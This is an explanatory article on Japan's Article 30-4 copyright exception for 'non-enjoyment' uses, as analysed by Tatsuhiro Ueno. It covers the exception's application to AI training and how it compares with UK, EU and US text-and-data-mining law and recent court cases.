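# Tatsuhiro Ueno's article on Japan's copyright exception for "non-enjoyment" purposes

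## The article and the 2018 amendment it explains

*The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes* is an article by Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, published in February 2021 in *GRUR International* (Oxford University Press, volume 70, issue 2, pages 145–152). It deals mainly with Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act. Ueno argues that copyright secures the owner's chance of payment from people who enjoy a work, so a use in which nobody enjoys the work lies outside copyright's inherent scope. Article 30-4 puts that idea into law by permitting such uses without the owner's consent, and Ueno suggests that other jurisdictions could learn from it.

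Most of the uses in question involve computers. A company might run a million newspaper articles through a program to find which words tend to occur together, without anyone reading the articles. Lawyers call this text and data mining (TDM), and Japan's statute calls it "data analysis". Training an AI model is one form of it. Ueno had been describing Japan as a "machine-learning paradise" since 2017. But the article came out almost two years before ChatGPT, and Ueno later dated the heated Japanese debate on AI and copyright to around 2023.

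### Why copying into a computer needs permission

Copyright gives the owner exclusive rights over certain acts, such as copying a work, performing it and transmitting it to the public, but not over reading it. A scholar can therefore read a thousand novels to learn how novelists open their chapters without anyone's consent, but needs consent to scan them so that a program can look for the pattern, because scanning makes copies. The *Copyright Act* (1970), in the government's English version on Japanese Law Translation, defines reproduction as the physical replication of a work by printing, photography, recording or "in any other way", which includes saving a file to a disk. In *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, published in 2024 and in English in 2026, Ueno says that putting works into a computer for machine learning can infringe copyright even if the copies never leave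 the company.

A copyright exception lets people use a work without the owner's consent, but only in defined situations. Japanese law calls such rules "limitations on rights". Some require the user to pay the owner, as when a publisher prints a poem in a school textbook, but Article 30-4 does not.

### From a closed list to flexible provisions

For decades Japan listed its copyright exceptions one by one. Articles 21 to 28 of the Act set out the owner's rights, and the articles from 30 onward name the situations in which those rights are limited, such as private copying, quotation and copying in libraries. Okumura (2017), in *著作権法制の明日*, a lecture on the future of copyright law, counted 34 such articles. Under a closed list, any use not on it infringes, however harmless it is and however closely it resembles a listed use. In *著作権法の一部を改正する法律 概要説明資料*, its explanatory outline of the 2018 amendment,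 the government acknowledged that unlisted acts were formally illegal and that critics had complained this discouraged people from using works.

Debate over a general clause started in 2007. Its advocates wanted a rule that would let courts excuse a fair use the legislature had not foreseen, and the proposal became known as "Japanese-style fair use", after the open-ended defence in US law. Shimanami (2011), in *著作権制限の一般規定*, reports their initial argument that courts had to stretch the wording of the specific exceptions when they wanted to allow a reasonable use. Shimanami frames the choice as either adding a general clause to the existing list of exceptions or replacing the list with such a clause. Ueno argued for a Japanese-style fair use clause in 2009.

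In 2009 the legislature added more exceptions, covering search engines, pictures of artworks offered for sale, copies that prevent transmission failures, and copies that arise when a computer runs a work. It added others in 2012, including one for testing new technology. *A General Clause on Copyright Limitations in Civil Law Countries* (2021), a book chapter on the fair use debate, places this practice within the civil-law tradition, where statutes usually list exceptions in detail.

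Former Article 47-7, one of the 2009 additions, was the direct predecessor of the rule Ueno's article explains. It permitted copying for data analysis, for both commercial and non-commercial purposes, and Ueno says it made Japan the first country with a TDM exception. But it covered only analysis "by using a computer" and did little for anyone who wanted to pass the copies on. According to the attorney Taichi Kakinuma in Storia Law's *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning*, a firm could collect works and train a model on them, but it would infringe copyright if it sold the training dataset to the public or posted it online, whether it had built the dataset for its own model or for other people's. Members of a consortium could not share a dataset among themselves either.

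Industry pushed for something broader. In July 2015 the government invited people to report uses of works that the law was obstructing, and it received 112 requests, according to Maeda (2019), *柔軟な権利制限規定について*. Officials first considered requests about search services, data analysis services, other services that collect and process information in bulk, back-end copying in computer systems, and reverse engineering of software. Machine translation services also came up, but the amendment left them out.

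Publishers were not persuaded. In its March 2017 response to the interim report of the subcommittee in charge, *文化審議会著作権分科会法制・基本問題小委員会 中間まとめに対する意見*, the Japan Book Publishers Association argued that small changes to existing exceptions would meet most of the requests. It also cited a survey in which mainstream businesses preferred clear rules to flexible ones that would leave them with the risk of a lawsuit, which counts against the view that companies want flexibility. The association conceded that technology was moving fast, that some uses barely affect rightholders, and that a degree of flexibility would help with those uses, but it firmly objected to importing US-style fair use.

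The solution came in a report that the Copyright Subdivision of the Cultural Council, the government's advisory body on cultural policy, issued in April 2017. Rather than ask whether Japan should have a general clause, the report sorted uses into three layers according to how much harm they were likely to do to rightholders, and matched the looseness of the drafting to the harm:

- Layer 1 holds uses that are not the ordinary use of a work and do not normally harm the owner. Here the law could afford broad and abstract wording.
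- Layer 2 holds uses that are also not the ordinary use of a work but may do the owner slight harm, such as showing a line or two of a book in search results. These called for some flexibility, within tighter conditions.
- Layer 3 holds uses that may well compete with the owner's market but serve a public purpose, such as teaching or news reporting. The legislature would have to weigh the interests for each purpose.

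Parliament passed the amendment in May 2018, and the flexible provisions took effect on 1 January 2019. *Copyright System in Japan*, an overview from the Copyright Research and Information Center in Tokyo, describes the aims as allowing services that use AI and big data without damaging the market for works, and covering future uses that nobody could yet describe. All three flexible provisions absorbed older exceptions. Article 30-4 absorbed the exceptions for data analysis and technology testing and put both under a general principle of non-enjoyment. Article 47-4 permits the copying that goes with running a work on a computer, such as caching, and the backup copies needed when someone repairs or replaces a device. Article 47-5 lets services that search for information or analyse data show small portions of works along with their results, so a plagiarism checker can display the passage that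 a student copied.

The data-analysis exception was already a decade old when the new law came into force. The 2018 amendment widened it and changed its justification. The 2009 rule had been one entry in a list, whereas the new one is an example of a broader category of uses that do not require the owner's permission.

### Article 30-4 clause by clause

The exception has a main text, three listed examples and a closing condition called the proviso. The main text applies where the user's purpose is neither to enjoy "the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work" nor to let another person enjoy them. The phrase echoes the Act's definition of a work as a creative expression of thoughts or sentiments, so the enjoyment that counts is enjoyment of what qualifies a work for protection.

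"Enjoyment" translates *kyōju*, which in ordinary Japanese means to receive something good and savour it. In October 2019 the Agency for Cultural Affairs published guidelines on the three flexible provisions, *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方*. Under their test, which SOFTIC's *議論のポイント* reproduces, an act is for enjoyment if it is directed at satisfying the intellectual or emotional wants of someone who reads, views or hears the work. The assessment takes into account how the work is used and the events leading up to that use, not only the user's stated purpose. The Agency considers that Article 30-4 does not apply if enjoyment is one of the purposes, even when the main purpose is something else.

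The three listed examples are these:

- Item (i) covers tests for developing technology that records or otherwise exploits works. A manufacturer may copy paintings to see how faithfully a new camera or printer renders them. The 2012 version of this exception reached only published works, and the new text has dropped that limit.
- Item (ii) covers data analysis, which the Act defines as extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing the language, sounds, images or other elements of a large number of works or a large volume of other data. The words "by using a computer" are gone. Ueno noted in 2023, in an annex to Xalabarder's *Scoping Study on the Practices and Challenges of Research Institutions*, that the exception can therefore cover analysis by hand.
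- Item (iii) covers computer processing and other uses in which no human perceives what the work expresses. It excludes the running of computer programs, which is how people ordinarily use a program.

The exception also covers "any other case" without a purpose of enjoyment, which makes it flexible because a use need not resemble any of the three listed items. SOFTIC's comparison of the old and new texts lists examples from the Agency's guidelines, and in some of them people do look at the works. For instance, a linguist may copy texts to trace how the spelling of a word has changed over time. The linguist reads the word, but not for what the author had to express. Another of the Agency's examples is copying photographs of a place to build a three-dimensional computer model of it.

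How the examples relate to the catch-all is disputed. The Japanese text joins them with *sono ta no*, which in Japanese statutes normally marks the items before it as instances of the category after it. Ueno reports in the 2024 article that some commentators therefore consider data analysis, a listed example, to be always a non-enjoyment use. A subcommittee of the Cultural Council took the other view in the General Understanding, its non-binding March 2024 document on AI and copyright. Under that document, a developer who trains a model to reproduce expression from the training works also has an enjoyment purpose and cannot rely on the exception. Ueno, who sat on the subcommittee, finds support for this view in Article 47-5, another part of the 2018 amendment, which also deals with data analysis but allows only minor output from the works, under conditions. Those conditions would be largely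 unnecessary if Article 30-4 already covered copying intended to produce such output.

The exception permits use "in any way", so a user may distribute works or transmit them to the public as well as copy them, provided the purpose remains one of non-enjoyment. In the 2023 annex, Ueno gives the example of a person who copies a large number of books for machine learning and then gives the dataset to others for their own analysis. Permitting such sharing removed the obstacle Kakinuma had found in the 2009 rule. The phrase "to the extent considered necessary" limits the use to what the task requires. The Act sets no percentage or page limit, so a user may copy complete works when an analysis needs them.

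A final proviso withdraws the exception where a use "would unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". That depends on what kind of work it is, what it is meant for and the circumstances in which someone uses it. Kakinuma reads the proviso narrowly, taking the owner's "interests" to be the payments that readers and viewers make for the satisfaction of reading or viewing. On this reading, a use that meets the conditions in the main text will rarely threaten those payments. As an exception, Kakinuma gives the example of a seller who digitises every comic by one artist and markets the files as a "training dataset". Buyers could train on the files, but they could also simply read them.

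Ueno's example in the 2023 annex is a different kind of work, a database made for data analysts. The 2009 rule had expressly excluded such databases. People don't use them for enjoyment, so when someone copies one for analysis, the maker loses no readers but does lose a sale to an analyst. If the proviso protects that sale, the owner's "interests" must include some income unrelated to enjoyment, and Kakinuma's definition is too narrow.

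## The argument that use without enjoyment needs no permission

Whether copyright protects income unrelated to enjoyment matters for more than databases, because Ueno's case for Article 30-4 depends on the answer. In *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes*, the argument runs as follows:

1. Copyright exists to secure the owner's opportunity to receive compensation.
2. Compensation comes from people who enjoy the work by reading, watching or listening to it.
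3. A use that aims at nobody's enjoyment takes no such opportunity away.
4. Copyright therefore "does not need to cover such exploitation".

Ueno's examples are text and data mining (TDM) and reverse engineering, which means taking a computer program apart to learn how it works. His conclusion is about what copyright needs to cover, and the user still needs an exception under the current Act. The theory explains why that exception can be so broad and require no payment. When the legislature lets a school copy a poem, it takes something from the poet and has to justify this by the value of teaching. If Ueno is right, a non-enjoyment use takes nothing that copyright protects, so it needs no public benefit to justify it, and a company may rely on the exception for profit.

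### Testing the premises

The claim that copyright secures a chance to be paid leaves out the owner's control over the work. An owner can refuse permission whatever the price offered, and according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, a Japanese court can order an infringer to stop even if the infringer was not at fault. Authors also have moral rights, such as the right to have their name on the work, which protect something other than income. Under Article 30-4, a novelist who objects to AI training on principle therefore loses the power to refuse it, though she loses no money. Ueno's theory has to treat that power as a means of getting paid, which fits most publishers well enough but not this novelist.

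Copyright owners are also sometimes paid for uses that don't involve enjoyment. Analysts pay for databases, and some owners now sell permission to use works with AI. The Japan Copyright Office, in *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, mentions that the Japan Academic Association for Copyright Clearance has begun to offer such licences. The market is still small. Chambers found few publicly known examples of training licences in Japan and no established practice on their terms.

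The hardest question for the theory is whether copyright protects the market for training licences. The size of that market cannot settle the question, because it depends on what the law requires. If Article 30-4 lets developers train for free, few will pay for permission, although some may still pay for clean files or access to an archive, and the shortage of licences will seem to confirm that owners lose nothing. If the law required permission, developers would buy licences, and training without one would look like a lost sale. An owner therefore needs to show more than that a developer would have paid if the law had required it. A critic might also pay to quote a novel if the law required it, yet few people think the quotation exception is unfair to novelists. The answer depends on which kinds of income copyright should reserve for the owner, and the theory assumes that only income from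 enjoyment counts.

The remaining premise, that a use nobody enjoys does not harm the owner, works well for a program that counts words. It is harder to accept when the developer never paid for a copy. Article 30-4 does not require lawful access, so according to the Chambers guide it may apply even to works a developer obtained unlawfully. On Ueno's theory, the author still loses nothing, because the developer was never going to read the book. The guide does warn that developers who collect training data from sites they know to be hosting pirated copies are more likely to be liable when the resulting model's output infringes.

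Generative AI puts more pressure on this premise. Nobody reads the training copies, but people do read what the model writes.

### A general model and one author's novels

Suppose a developer copies 50,000 novels to train a general language model. The developer then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on ten novels by one living author, so that customers can get passages from those novels on request.

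The general training is data analysis, and Article 30-4 ordinarily covers it. The model may occasionally produce a paragraph from one of the 50,000 novels. Under the General Understanding, such an overlap does not ordinarily show that the developer had an enjoyment purpose during training, but overlaps that occur "remarkably frequently" may count as one factor pointing to such a purpose. The December 2023 draft did not include the word "remarkably". It was added because Ueno objected that, without it, businesses might feel unable to rely on Article 30-4 unless they took steps to prevent frequent overlaps.

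The fine-tuning is different because the developer wants customers to read the author's own sentences. Under the subcommittee's rule on coexisting purposes, the exception covers neither the training nor the collection and preparation of the ten novels, so the developer needs the author's permission unless another exception applies. The subcommittee added that fine-tuning on a small amount of data can sometimes fall under this rule even if the developer did not intend to reproduce anything.

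So far the rule fits Ueno's theory. A customer who can get the passages from the model may not buy the book, so the author may lose income from readers even though no human reads the training copies. But purpose is hard to prove, because developers rarely announce that they want their models to reproduce novels. Many know that a model will memorise some passages, would prefer that it did not, and release it anyway. Neither the theory nor the General Understanding gives a clear answer for these developers.

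Some commentators regard data analysis as always a non-enjoyment use, which would avoid the question of purpose. Ueno names Yasuyuki Echi, a copyright scholar, and Makiko Takabe, who spoke at a meeting of the Copyright Subdivision in March 2024. On their view, the fine-tuning in the example would satisfy the main text of Article 30-4, and the author would have to rely on the proviso or sue over the model's output. Echi's approach could still protect the author, because Echi also reads the proviso more broadly than Ueno does. The dispute would then be about how much harm the developer caused rather than what the developer intended, and harm is probably easier to prove. However, as Ueno points out, this reading leaves the conditions in Article 47-5 with little effect.

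Even if the training was lawful, a passage the model produces can infringe if it is similar to the novel and depends on it. Similarity means sharing the novel's original expression, rather than its facts or ideas. Dependence means the new text derives from the old one, so an author who independently writes the same sentence does not infringe. Under the General Understanding, if the novel was in the training data, courts should generally presume dependence, even if the person using the model had never heard of the book. That person can rebut the presumption by showing that technical measures keep the model from producing the expression it was trained on.

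The user is normally the infringer, but according to Chambers, a court may treat the company behind the model as the infringer if the model often produces infringing text, or if the company knew this was likely and did nothing. The court might order the company to remove the novels from its dataset. It would not ordinarily order the company to delete the model, because a model is not usually a copy of the works, but it might if the model was highly likely to produce infringing material.

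The developer could also use retrieval-augmented generation, leaving the ten novels out of training and having the system search them when a customer asks a question, then quote a line in the answer. The customer is meant to read the line, so Article 30-4 may not apply, but the subcommittee thought Article 47-5 might. The quotation would have to be minor, and incidental to providing the results of a search or analysis. Whether a use is minor depends on how much of the work appears, in what proportion, and how precisely the service displays it. Ueno compares the system to a service that recommends medical treatment and shows doctors short extracts from the case reports behind the recommendation.

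Article 47-5 allows quotation because the harm to the author is slight, even though the customer may well enjoy the quoted line. Systems that retrieve and quote works therefore rely on a weaker argument than Ueno's argument about non-enjoyment, and they must meet tighter conditions. Ueno expects the scope of Article 47-5 to become a major issue in Japan.

### Training aimed at one creator's style

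Suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on the same ten novels but keeps it from reproducing any passages. The model then writes thousands of new stories in the author's style, and some readers buy these instead of the author's next book. If the developer never aimed to reproduce the author's expression, the training satisfies the main text of Article 30-4. The author's remaining argument is that the training "would unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests under the proviso.

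Most of the subcommittee thought the proviso would not apply where AI output reduces demand for a creator's works but shares only their style or ideas, because copyright protects only expression. A minority replied that the "interests of the copyright owner" in the proviso need not be the same as the damage caused by infringement, so the proviso could apply where AI output displaces demand for a particular creator's works. According to Ueno, the members argued over the wording through repeated revisions, and this is the only place where the General Understanding records minority opinions in the main text instead of a footnote.

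Ueno sides with the majority. The first objection to the minority view is that copyright does not protect style, so losing sales to an imitator can hardly be an "unreasonable" prejudice to a copyright owner's interests. This objection partly assumes that the proviso protects only interests that copyright protects elsewhere, which the minority denies.

Ueno's comparison with reverse engineering is harder to answer. Everyone agrees that Article 30-4 lets a programmer copy a rival's program to study it. The programmer may then write a competing program that uses the same unprotected algorithms, and the rival may lose customers. If lost demand were enough to trigger the proviso, the proviso would seem to apply here too. The minority could reply that a model can produce imitations far faster than a programmer can write competing software, and the proviso does refer to the circumstances of the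 use. But whether the copying was lawful would then depend on how successful the imitations were, which a developer cannot know when copying the novels.

The last objection is that the minority view could discourage developers from building specialised models. Ueno gives no figures for this, and the size of the effect would depend on how many such models focus on a single creator.

The dispute also shows that the theory needs more precise wording. The author in this example does lose money that readers would have paid for enjoyment. But those readers enjoy a different text, and Ueno's conclusion holds only if copyright secures payment for enjoying the work itself. Copyright has long treated human imitators this way, though it leaves the author uncompensated even though the ten novels made the imitation possible.

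### Databases made for analysis

Nobody disputes that the proviso protects databases made for analysis when they are on sale, but there is disagreement about whether it protects anything else. Ueno thinks it generally does not when the copying was already allowed under the 2009 rule, because the 2018 amendment was meant to widen the exception and a parliamentary committee resolved that uses already exempt should remain so. Ueno accepts that the proviso may reach further for acts that became lawful only in 2018, such as passing a dataset on to others. Kakinuma's example of a seller of digitised comics would belong to this second group. Echi takes the opposite view, and the subcommittee did not settle the disagreement.

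It discussed when copying ordinary web pages might amount to copying a database made for analysis. For example, a newspaper might post its articles for people to read and also sell access to an API, through which programs can fetch the same material organised for analysis. If a developer avoids the fee by copying the articles from the public pages, and the resulting collection reproduces the original expression of the paid database, the proviso may apply and the developer may need permission.

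The newspaper may have a case even if its database is not yet on sale. If it blocks AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, and has built or licensed databases for analysis before, that may suggest it plans to sell one. A developer who gets around the block and copies the site in bulk may then be harming a future market for the database. Without such a market, a notice to crawlers is not enough. Chambers notes that robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers should leave alone, does not by itself exclude Article 30-4. Ueno considers that the owner could ask a court to stop the collecting early if it is likely enough to end in a copy of the database.

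Ueno stresses how much the newspaper would have to prove. Its database must show creativity in the selection or systematic arrangement of information. It must also be organised for analysis, and Ueno does not think that licensing a standard article archive for TDM is enough. Finally, the developer's collection must share the creative part of the database, which for a newspaper is the editors' choice of topics to cover from the world's events. Copying the whole site may well meet that last condition, but copying a scattered sample probably does not.

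Even then, the developer infringes only the copyright in the database. Article 30-4 still covers use of the individual articles, because the subcommittee did not consider that harm to the market for the database also harms the market for each article in it. A freelance journalist who owns the copyright in one article therefore cannot use this argument, even if the newspaper can. The limit to the database is also due to Ueno. The draft for the final meeting on 29 February 2024 did not limit the proviso in this way, and the subcommittee added the words "in relation to the relevant database work" after he had raised the point repeatedly.

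The Agency for Cultural Affairs seemed to suggest otherwise in a July 2024 checklist, which told copyright owners that they could legally prevent unauthorised training on their works by having the works sold as part of a database for AI training. Ueno objected that the General Understanding gives owners no such power over the works themselves.

This is the nearest thing Japan has to an official answer on the market for training licences. Sales to analysts count for someone who makes a product for analysts, but not for the author of an article or a novel. Ueno's premises alone do not imply that distinction, since nobody enjoys the work in either case, but they could with a small change. Analysts are the only customers for a database made for analysis, so its maker could not expect to be paid without protection, whereas a novelist still has readers. On this version, copyright protects the owner's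 main market but does not guarantee a fee for every valuable use. This is easier to defend than the claim that only enjoyment counts, but it gives up the simple rule that made the theory attractive.

### Courts and government since 2025

No Japanese court appears to have ruled on whether Article 30-4 covers AI training. The subcommittee wrote the General Understanding partly to avoid waiting for such rulings. It met seven times between July 2023 and February 2024, and its draft received 24,938 public comments. Ueno took part in the process he describes and won some of the arguments.

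The first rulings may come from suits against Perplexity, a US company whose AI search service answers questions using material from the web. The Yomiuri Shimbun group sued in Tokyo in August 2025 and is seeking about ¥2.1 billion, according to the OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026). Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun filed a joint suit the same month, seeking ¥2.2 billion each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach* (2025). The newspapers allege, among other things, that Perplexity used paywalled articles and ignored robots.txt. Perplexity disputes the claims. Both suits were pending in September 2026.

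Chambers expects the newspapers' cases against Perplexity to test the proviso, but they may do little to clarify the law on training. Perplexity's customers read its answers, so a court could decide the cases on whether the extracts are minor enough for Article 47-5. It could also rule for the newspapers on grounds other than copyright. In 2005 the Intellectual Property High Court held that copyright did not protect the Yomiuri's online headlines, but it still awarded damages against a company that had repeatedly copied them for profit, because the headlines had taken considerable labour and expense to produce.

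The government has not changed Article 30-4 so far. Parliament revised the Copyright Act in June 2026, but the change described in News On Japan's *Japan Expands Copyright to Include Background Music* is a new right to royalties for performers and record companies. *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reports that the annual intellectual property plan, also from June, promised work on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights.

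It also promised a transparency code for generative AI, which the Cabinet Office published in August. Companies that accept the code must follow its principles or explain why they do not. They should publish information about their training data and crawlers, and tell copyright owners who are preparing legal action, on request, whether particular web addresses were in the training data. Users whose output resembles an existing work may ask the same question. If the answer is yes, an owner must still overcome Article 30-4 to challenge the training itself, but has evidence of dependence for a claim about the output.

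The code is voluntary, and the government does not check what companies file. *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that five companies filed on the first day, 26 October 2026. Two of them, Google and the Japanese firm ABEJA, said they would not answer owners' questions about individual web addresses.

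## How the Japanese rule compares with US, UK and EU law

In the abstract of *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes*, Ueno writes that Japan's flexible provisions "differ widely" from the US fair use clause and the UK fair dealing provisions, but that "some similar theories can be found in Europe". European legislation on data analysis, however, is stricter than Japan's.

Fair use is a single defence for every kind of use. After the copying has taken place, a US court weighs four factors together: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Article 30-4 instead fixes one kind of purpose in advance and adds the proviso, so a court does not have to ask how much the user added or how valuable the result is to the public.

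Fair use may protect a comedian who parodies a song, but Article 30-4 does not, because the audience is meant to enjoy the parts of the original it recognises. A manufacturer that copies paintings to test a scanner can check the Japanese statute to see whether this is allowed, whereas in the US it would have to predict how a judge would weigh the fair use factors. Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025) describes Article 30-4 as less general than fair use but more flexible than Japan's earlier exceptions.

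UK fair dealing law lists the acceptable purposes, such as criticism, news reporting and non-commercial research, and a court then decides whether the use was fair. Article 30-4 uses an open category instead of a list, and a proviso instead of a fairness test. The proviso creates some of the same uncertainty as US fair use, because Japanese scholars still disagree about which harms count.

### The exceptions for data analysis

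The UK, the EU and Japan have statutory exceptions for text and data mining, but the US does not. Ueno compared them in 2023 in the annex to Xalabarder's study for the World Intellectual Property Organization. Ueno's 2024 lecture slides, *生成AIと情報解析規定*, set out the features of Japan's rule.

The UK added section 29A to its Copyright, Designs and Patents Act in 2014. The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market has an exception for research bodies in Article 3 and one for everyone in Article 4.

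| | UK, section 29A | EU, Article 3 | EU, Article 4 | Japan, Article 30-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may benefit | Anyone with lawful access | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone | Anyone |
| Commercial purposes | No | Scientific research only | Yes | Yes |
| Lawful access | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Permitted acts | Copying, but not passing copies on | Copying and extraction from databases | Copying and extraction from databases | Any use, including distribution |
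| Opt-out by the owner | No | No | Yes | No |
| Contract terms forbidding the analysis | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Enforceable | No rule against them |
| Safeguard for owners | None specified | Three-step test | Three-step test | Proviso |

The UK's ban on commercial purposes applies to the reason for the analysis, not to later use of the results. Under UK Intellectual Property Office guidance that Ueno cites, a researcher whose original purpose was solely non-commercial may publish the findings in a for-profit journal. But giving the copied texts to a colleague without the copyright owner's authorisation infringes copyright. Japanese law would allow the researcher to share them with the colleague for further analysis.

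A university can still use the exception in Article 3 of the EU directive when it partners with a company and uses the company's tools. It loses the exception if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to the results.

In his 2024 slides, Ueno ranks five jurisdictions from the narrowest (the UK) to the broadest (Japan), but adds that Japan does not stop contracts or technical locks from overriding its exception. Singapore also permits commercial analysis, and it protects users against contract terms that would override its exception. A Japanese publisher could put its archive behind a login and make subscribers agree not to mine it. A subscriber who mined it anyway might be in breach of contract even if Article 30-4 covered the copying. Under Article 4 of the EU directive, the same subscriber could also be liable for copyright infringement if the publisher had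 properly reserved its rights.

### Training on news articles against the publisher's wishes

Suppose a company copies 200,000 news articles from open websites to train a language model that it will sell. Each site carries a machine-readable notice reserving the right to mine the articles. The company does not want the model to reproduce the articles, and the publishers neither sell nor plan to sell a database for analysis.

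In Japan the copying is lawful. The notice alone has no effect, and without a database for sale, the publishers have little basis to invoke the proviso.

In the UK, the company needs permission because section 29A does not cover its commercial purpose. It would need permission even without the notice.

In the EU, the company cannot use Article 3 because it is not a research organisation. Article 4 would have let it copy the articles if there had been no notice. That exception does not apply to works whose owners have expressly reserved their rights, and a machine-readable notice is an appropriate way to reserve them for material online.

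In the US, a judge would have to weigh the four fair use factors. Publishers might use the notice as evidence that they wanted to sell licences, but it is not itself a factor. The company would have to decide whether to train without knowing how the judge would rule.

The UK, the EU and Japan would all allow a university to copy the same articles for non-commercial research, regardless of the notice. They differ on whether a business may do the same.

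The UK nearly adopted a rule similar to Japan's. In June 2022 its government decided to allow text and data mining for any purpose, and copyright owners could not have opted out or excluded the exception by contract. Their main safeguard would have been the requirement that miners have lawful access to the works. The government argued that the change would make the UK more competitive and accepted that owners would no longer be able to charge for UK mining licences, but it later dropped the plan. In a consultation that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, the government favoured allowing commercial mining with an opt-out, which would have led to the same result for the company in the example as EU law. Parliament did not adopt that exception in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but required ministers to report on the options.

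In its 2022 plan, the UK government accepted that copyright owners would lose licence fees because it thought the benefit to innovation was worth the loss. Ueno's justification is unusual because it holds that owners were never entitled to those fees.

### A "machine-learning paradise"

The example also shows why Ueno calls Japan a "machine-learning paradise". A developer there may train for profit without checking for opt-outs or proving that it had lawful access. Ueno began using the phrase before parliament passed Article 30-4, so it first described the narrower 2009 rule. In 2021 Ueno used it in the title of an article for a Japanese AI journal.

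The 2024 slides divide generative AI into an input side, where a developer trains a model on works, and an output side, where someone generates and uses new material. The data-analysis exception applies only to the input side. Ueno favors keeping training free and developing techniques that prevent unlawful output. A committee at NEDO, a Japanese government research agency, studied such techniques from November 2023 to March 2024.

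Takeshi Maeda, a copyright scholar whose 2024 essay Ueno quotes in the slides, accepts the "paradise" label but rejects the interpretation that Japan sacrificed authors to attract AI companies. Like Ueno, he argues that owners have no interest in these uses that copyright should protect. This argument supports the rule only for someone who already accepts the theory behind it, so an author who wants a fee for training will still see the rule as a loss.

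### US rulings on AI training

US judges have disagreed about whether that lost fee counts. The first ruling on fair use and AI training went against the developer, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled largely for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, against Ross Intelligence. Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to develop a rival search engine. Bibas held that Ross had harmed a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had entered it.

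Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that one of them, William Alsup, held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Article 30-4 does not require lawful access, so a Japanese court would have had less reason to separate the training from how Anthropic obtained the books.

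In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Meta's use of thirteen authors' books was highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the originals. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, but they had produced no evidence of it.

Like Ueno and unlike Bibas, both California judges refused to count the loss of training licence fees as harm. They disagreed about competition from a model's output. Chhabria thought that a flood of AI-written books could harm authors even if none of the books copied theirs. Alsup compared that complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Most members of the Japanese subcommittee would side with Alsup, because they did not count competition from imitations of style.

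These rulings do not establish whether AI training is fair use in general. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both California decisions depended on the evidence in each case. The US Copyright Office had also concluded in May 2025 that some training may be fair use and some may not.

The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit heard Ross's appeal on 11 June 2026, according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* on the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. One question was whether fair use protects training for a search engine "that produced only non-infringing outputs". Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the court ruled on 29 September that training is not fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging. This report comes from a single news site and needs caution.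 If it is right, the court took the opposite view from Ueno on what copyright protects.

In New York, OpenAI and its co-defendants have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule for them without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, opposed the request in an October brief. It argues that "robust" markets for training licences exist and that courts should count harm to those markets. It also argues that US cases allowing reverse engineering do not help AI developers, whereas Ueno relies on a comparison with reverse engineering. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the law as unsettled on 5 November.

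### The first generative AI case at the EU Court of Justice

C-250/25, *Like Company v Google*, is the Court of Justice's first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued over Google's Gemini chatbot, which retrieves news articles from the web and uses them to answer questions. It also alleged that Google had trained its models on the articles. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court on how to decide the case. His opinion does not bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under deliberation.

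According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar advises that the questions about training are inadmissible. He gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and the press publishers' right covers only "online use", which does not include training. He still thinks the TDM exception generally permits training.

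That brings EU law close to Japan's result, but through different reasoning. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats training as involving reproduction, which falls within the owner's exclusive rights. The company may train only because the legislature made an exception, and the legislature can attach conditions to an exception, such as letting owners opt out. On Ueno's theory an opt-out makes little sense, because an owner cannot reserve a use that copyright was never supposed to control.

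The opt-out may protect publishers less than it appears to. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, cites Szpunar's observation that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot and its search engine. A publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results and lose readers. Schrepel also notes that Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce income from it. Szpunar concludes that the exception applies despite this loss, so his argument does not depend on Ueno's claim that owners lose nothing.

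Szpunar's advice on the chatbot's answers is closer to the enjoyment theory. An answer may infringe the publisher's right if it reuses an article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, but retelling the facts is not enough. It also matters whether the chatbot bypassed a paywall or another technical barrier.

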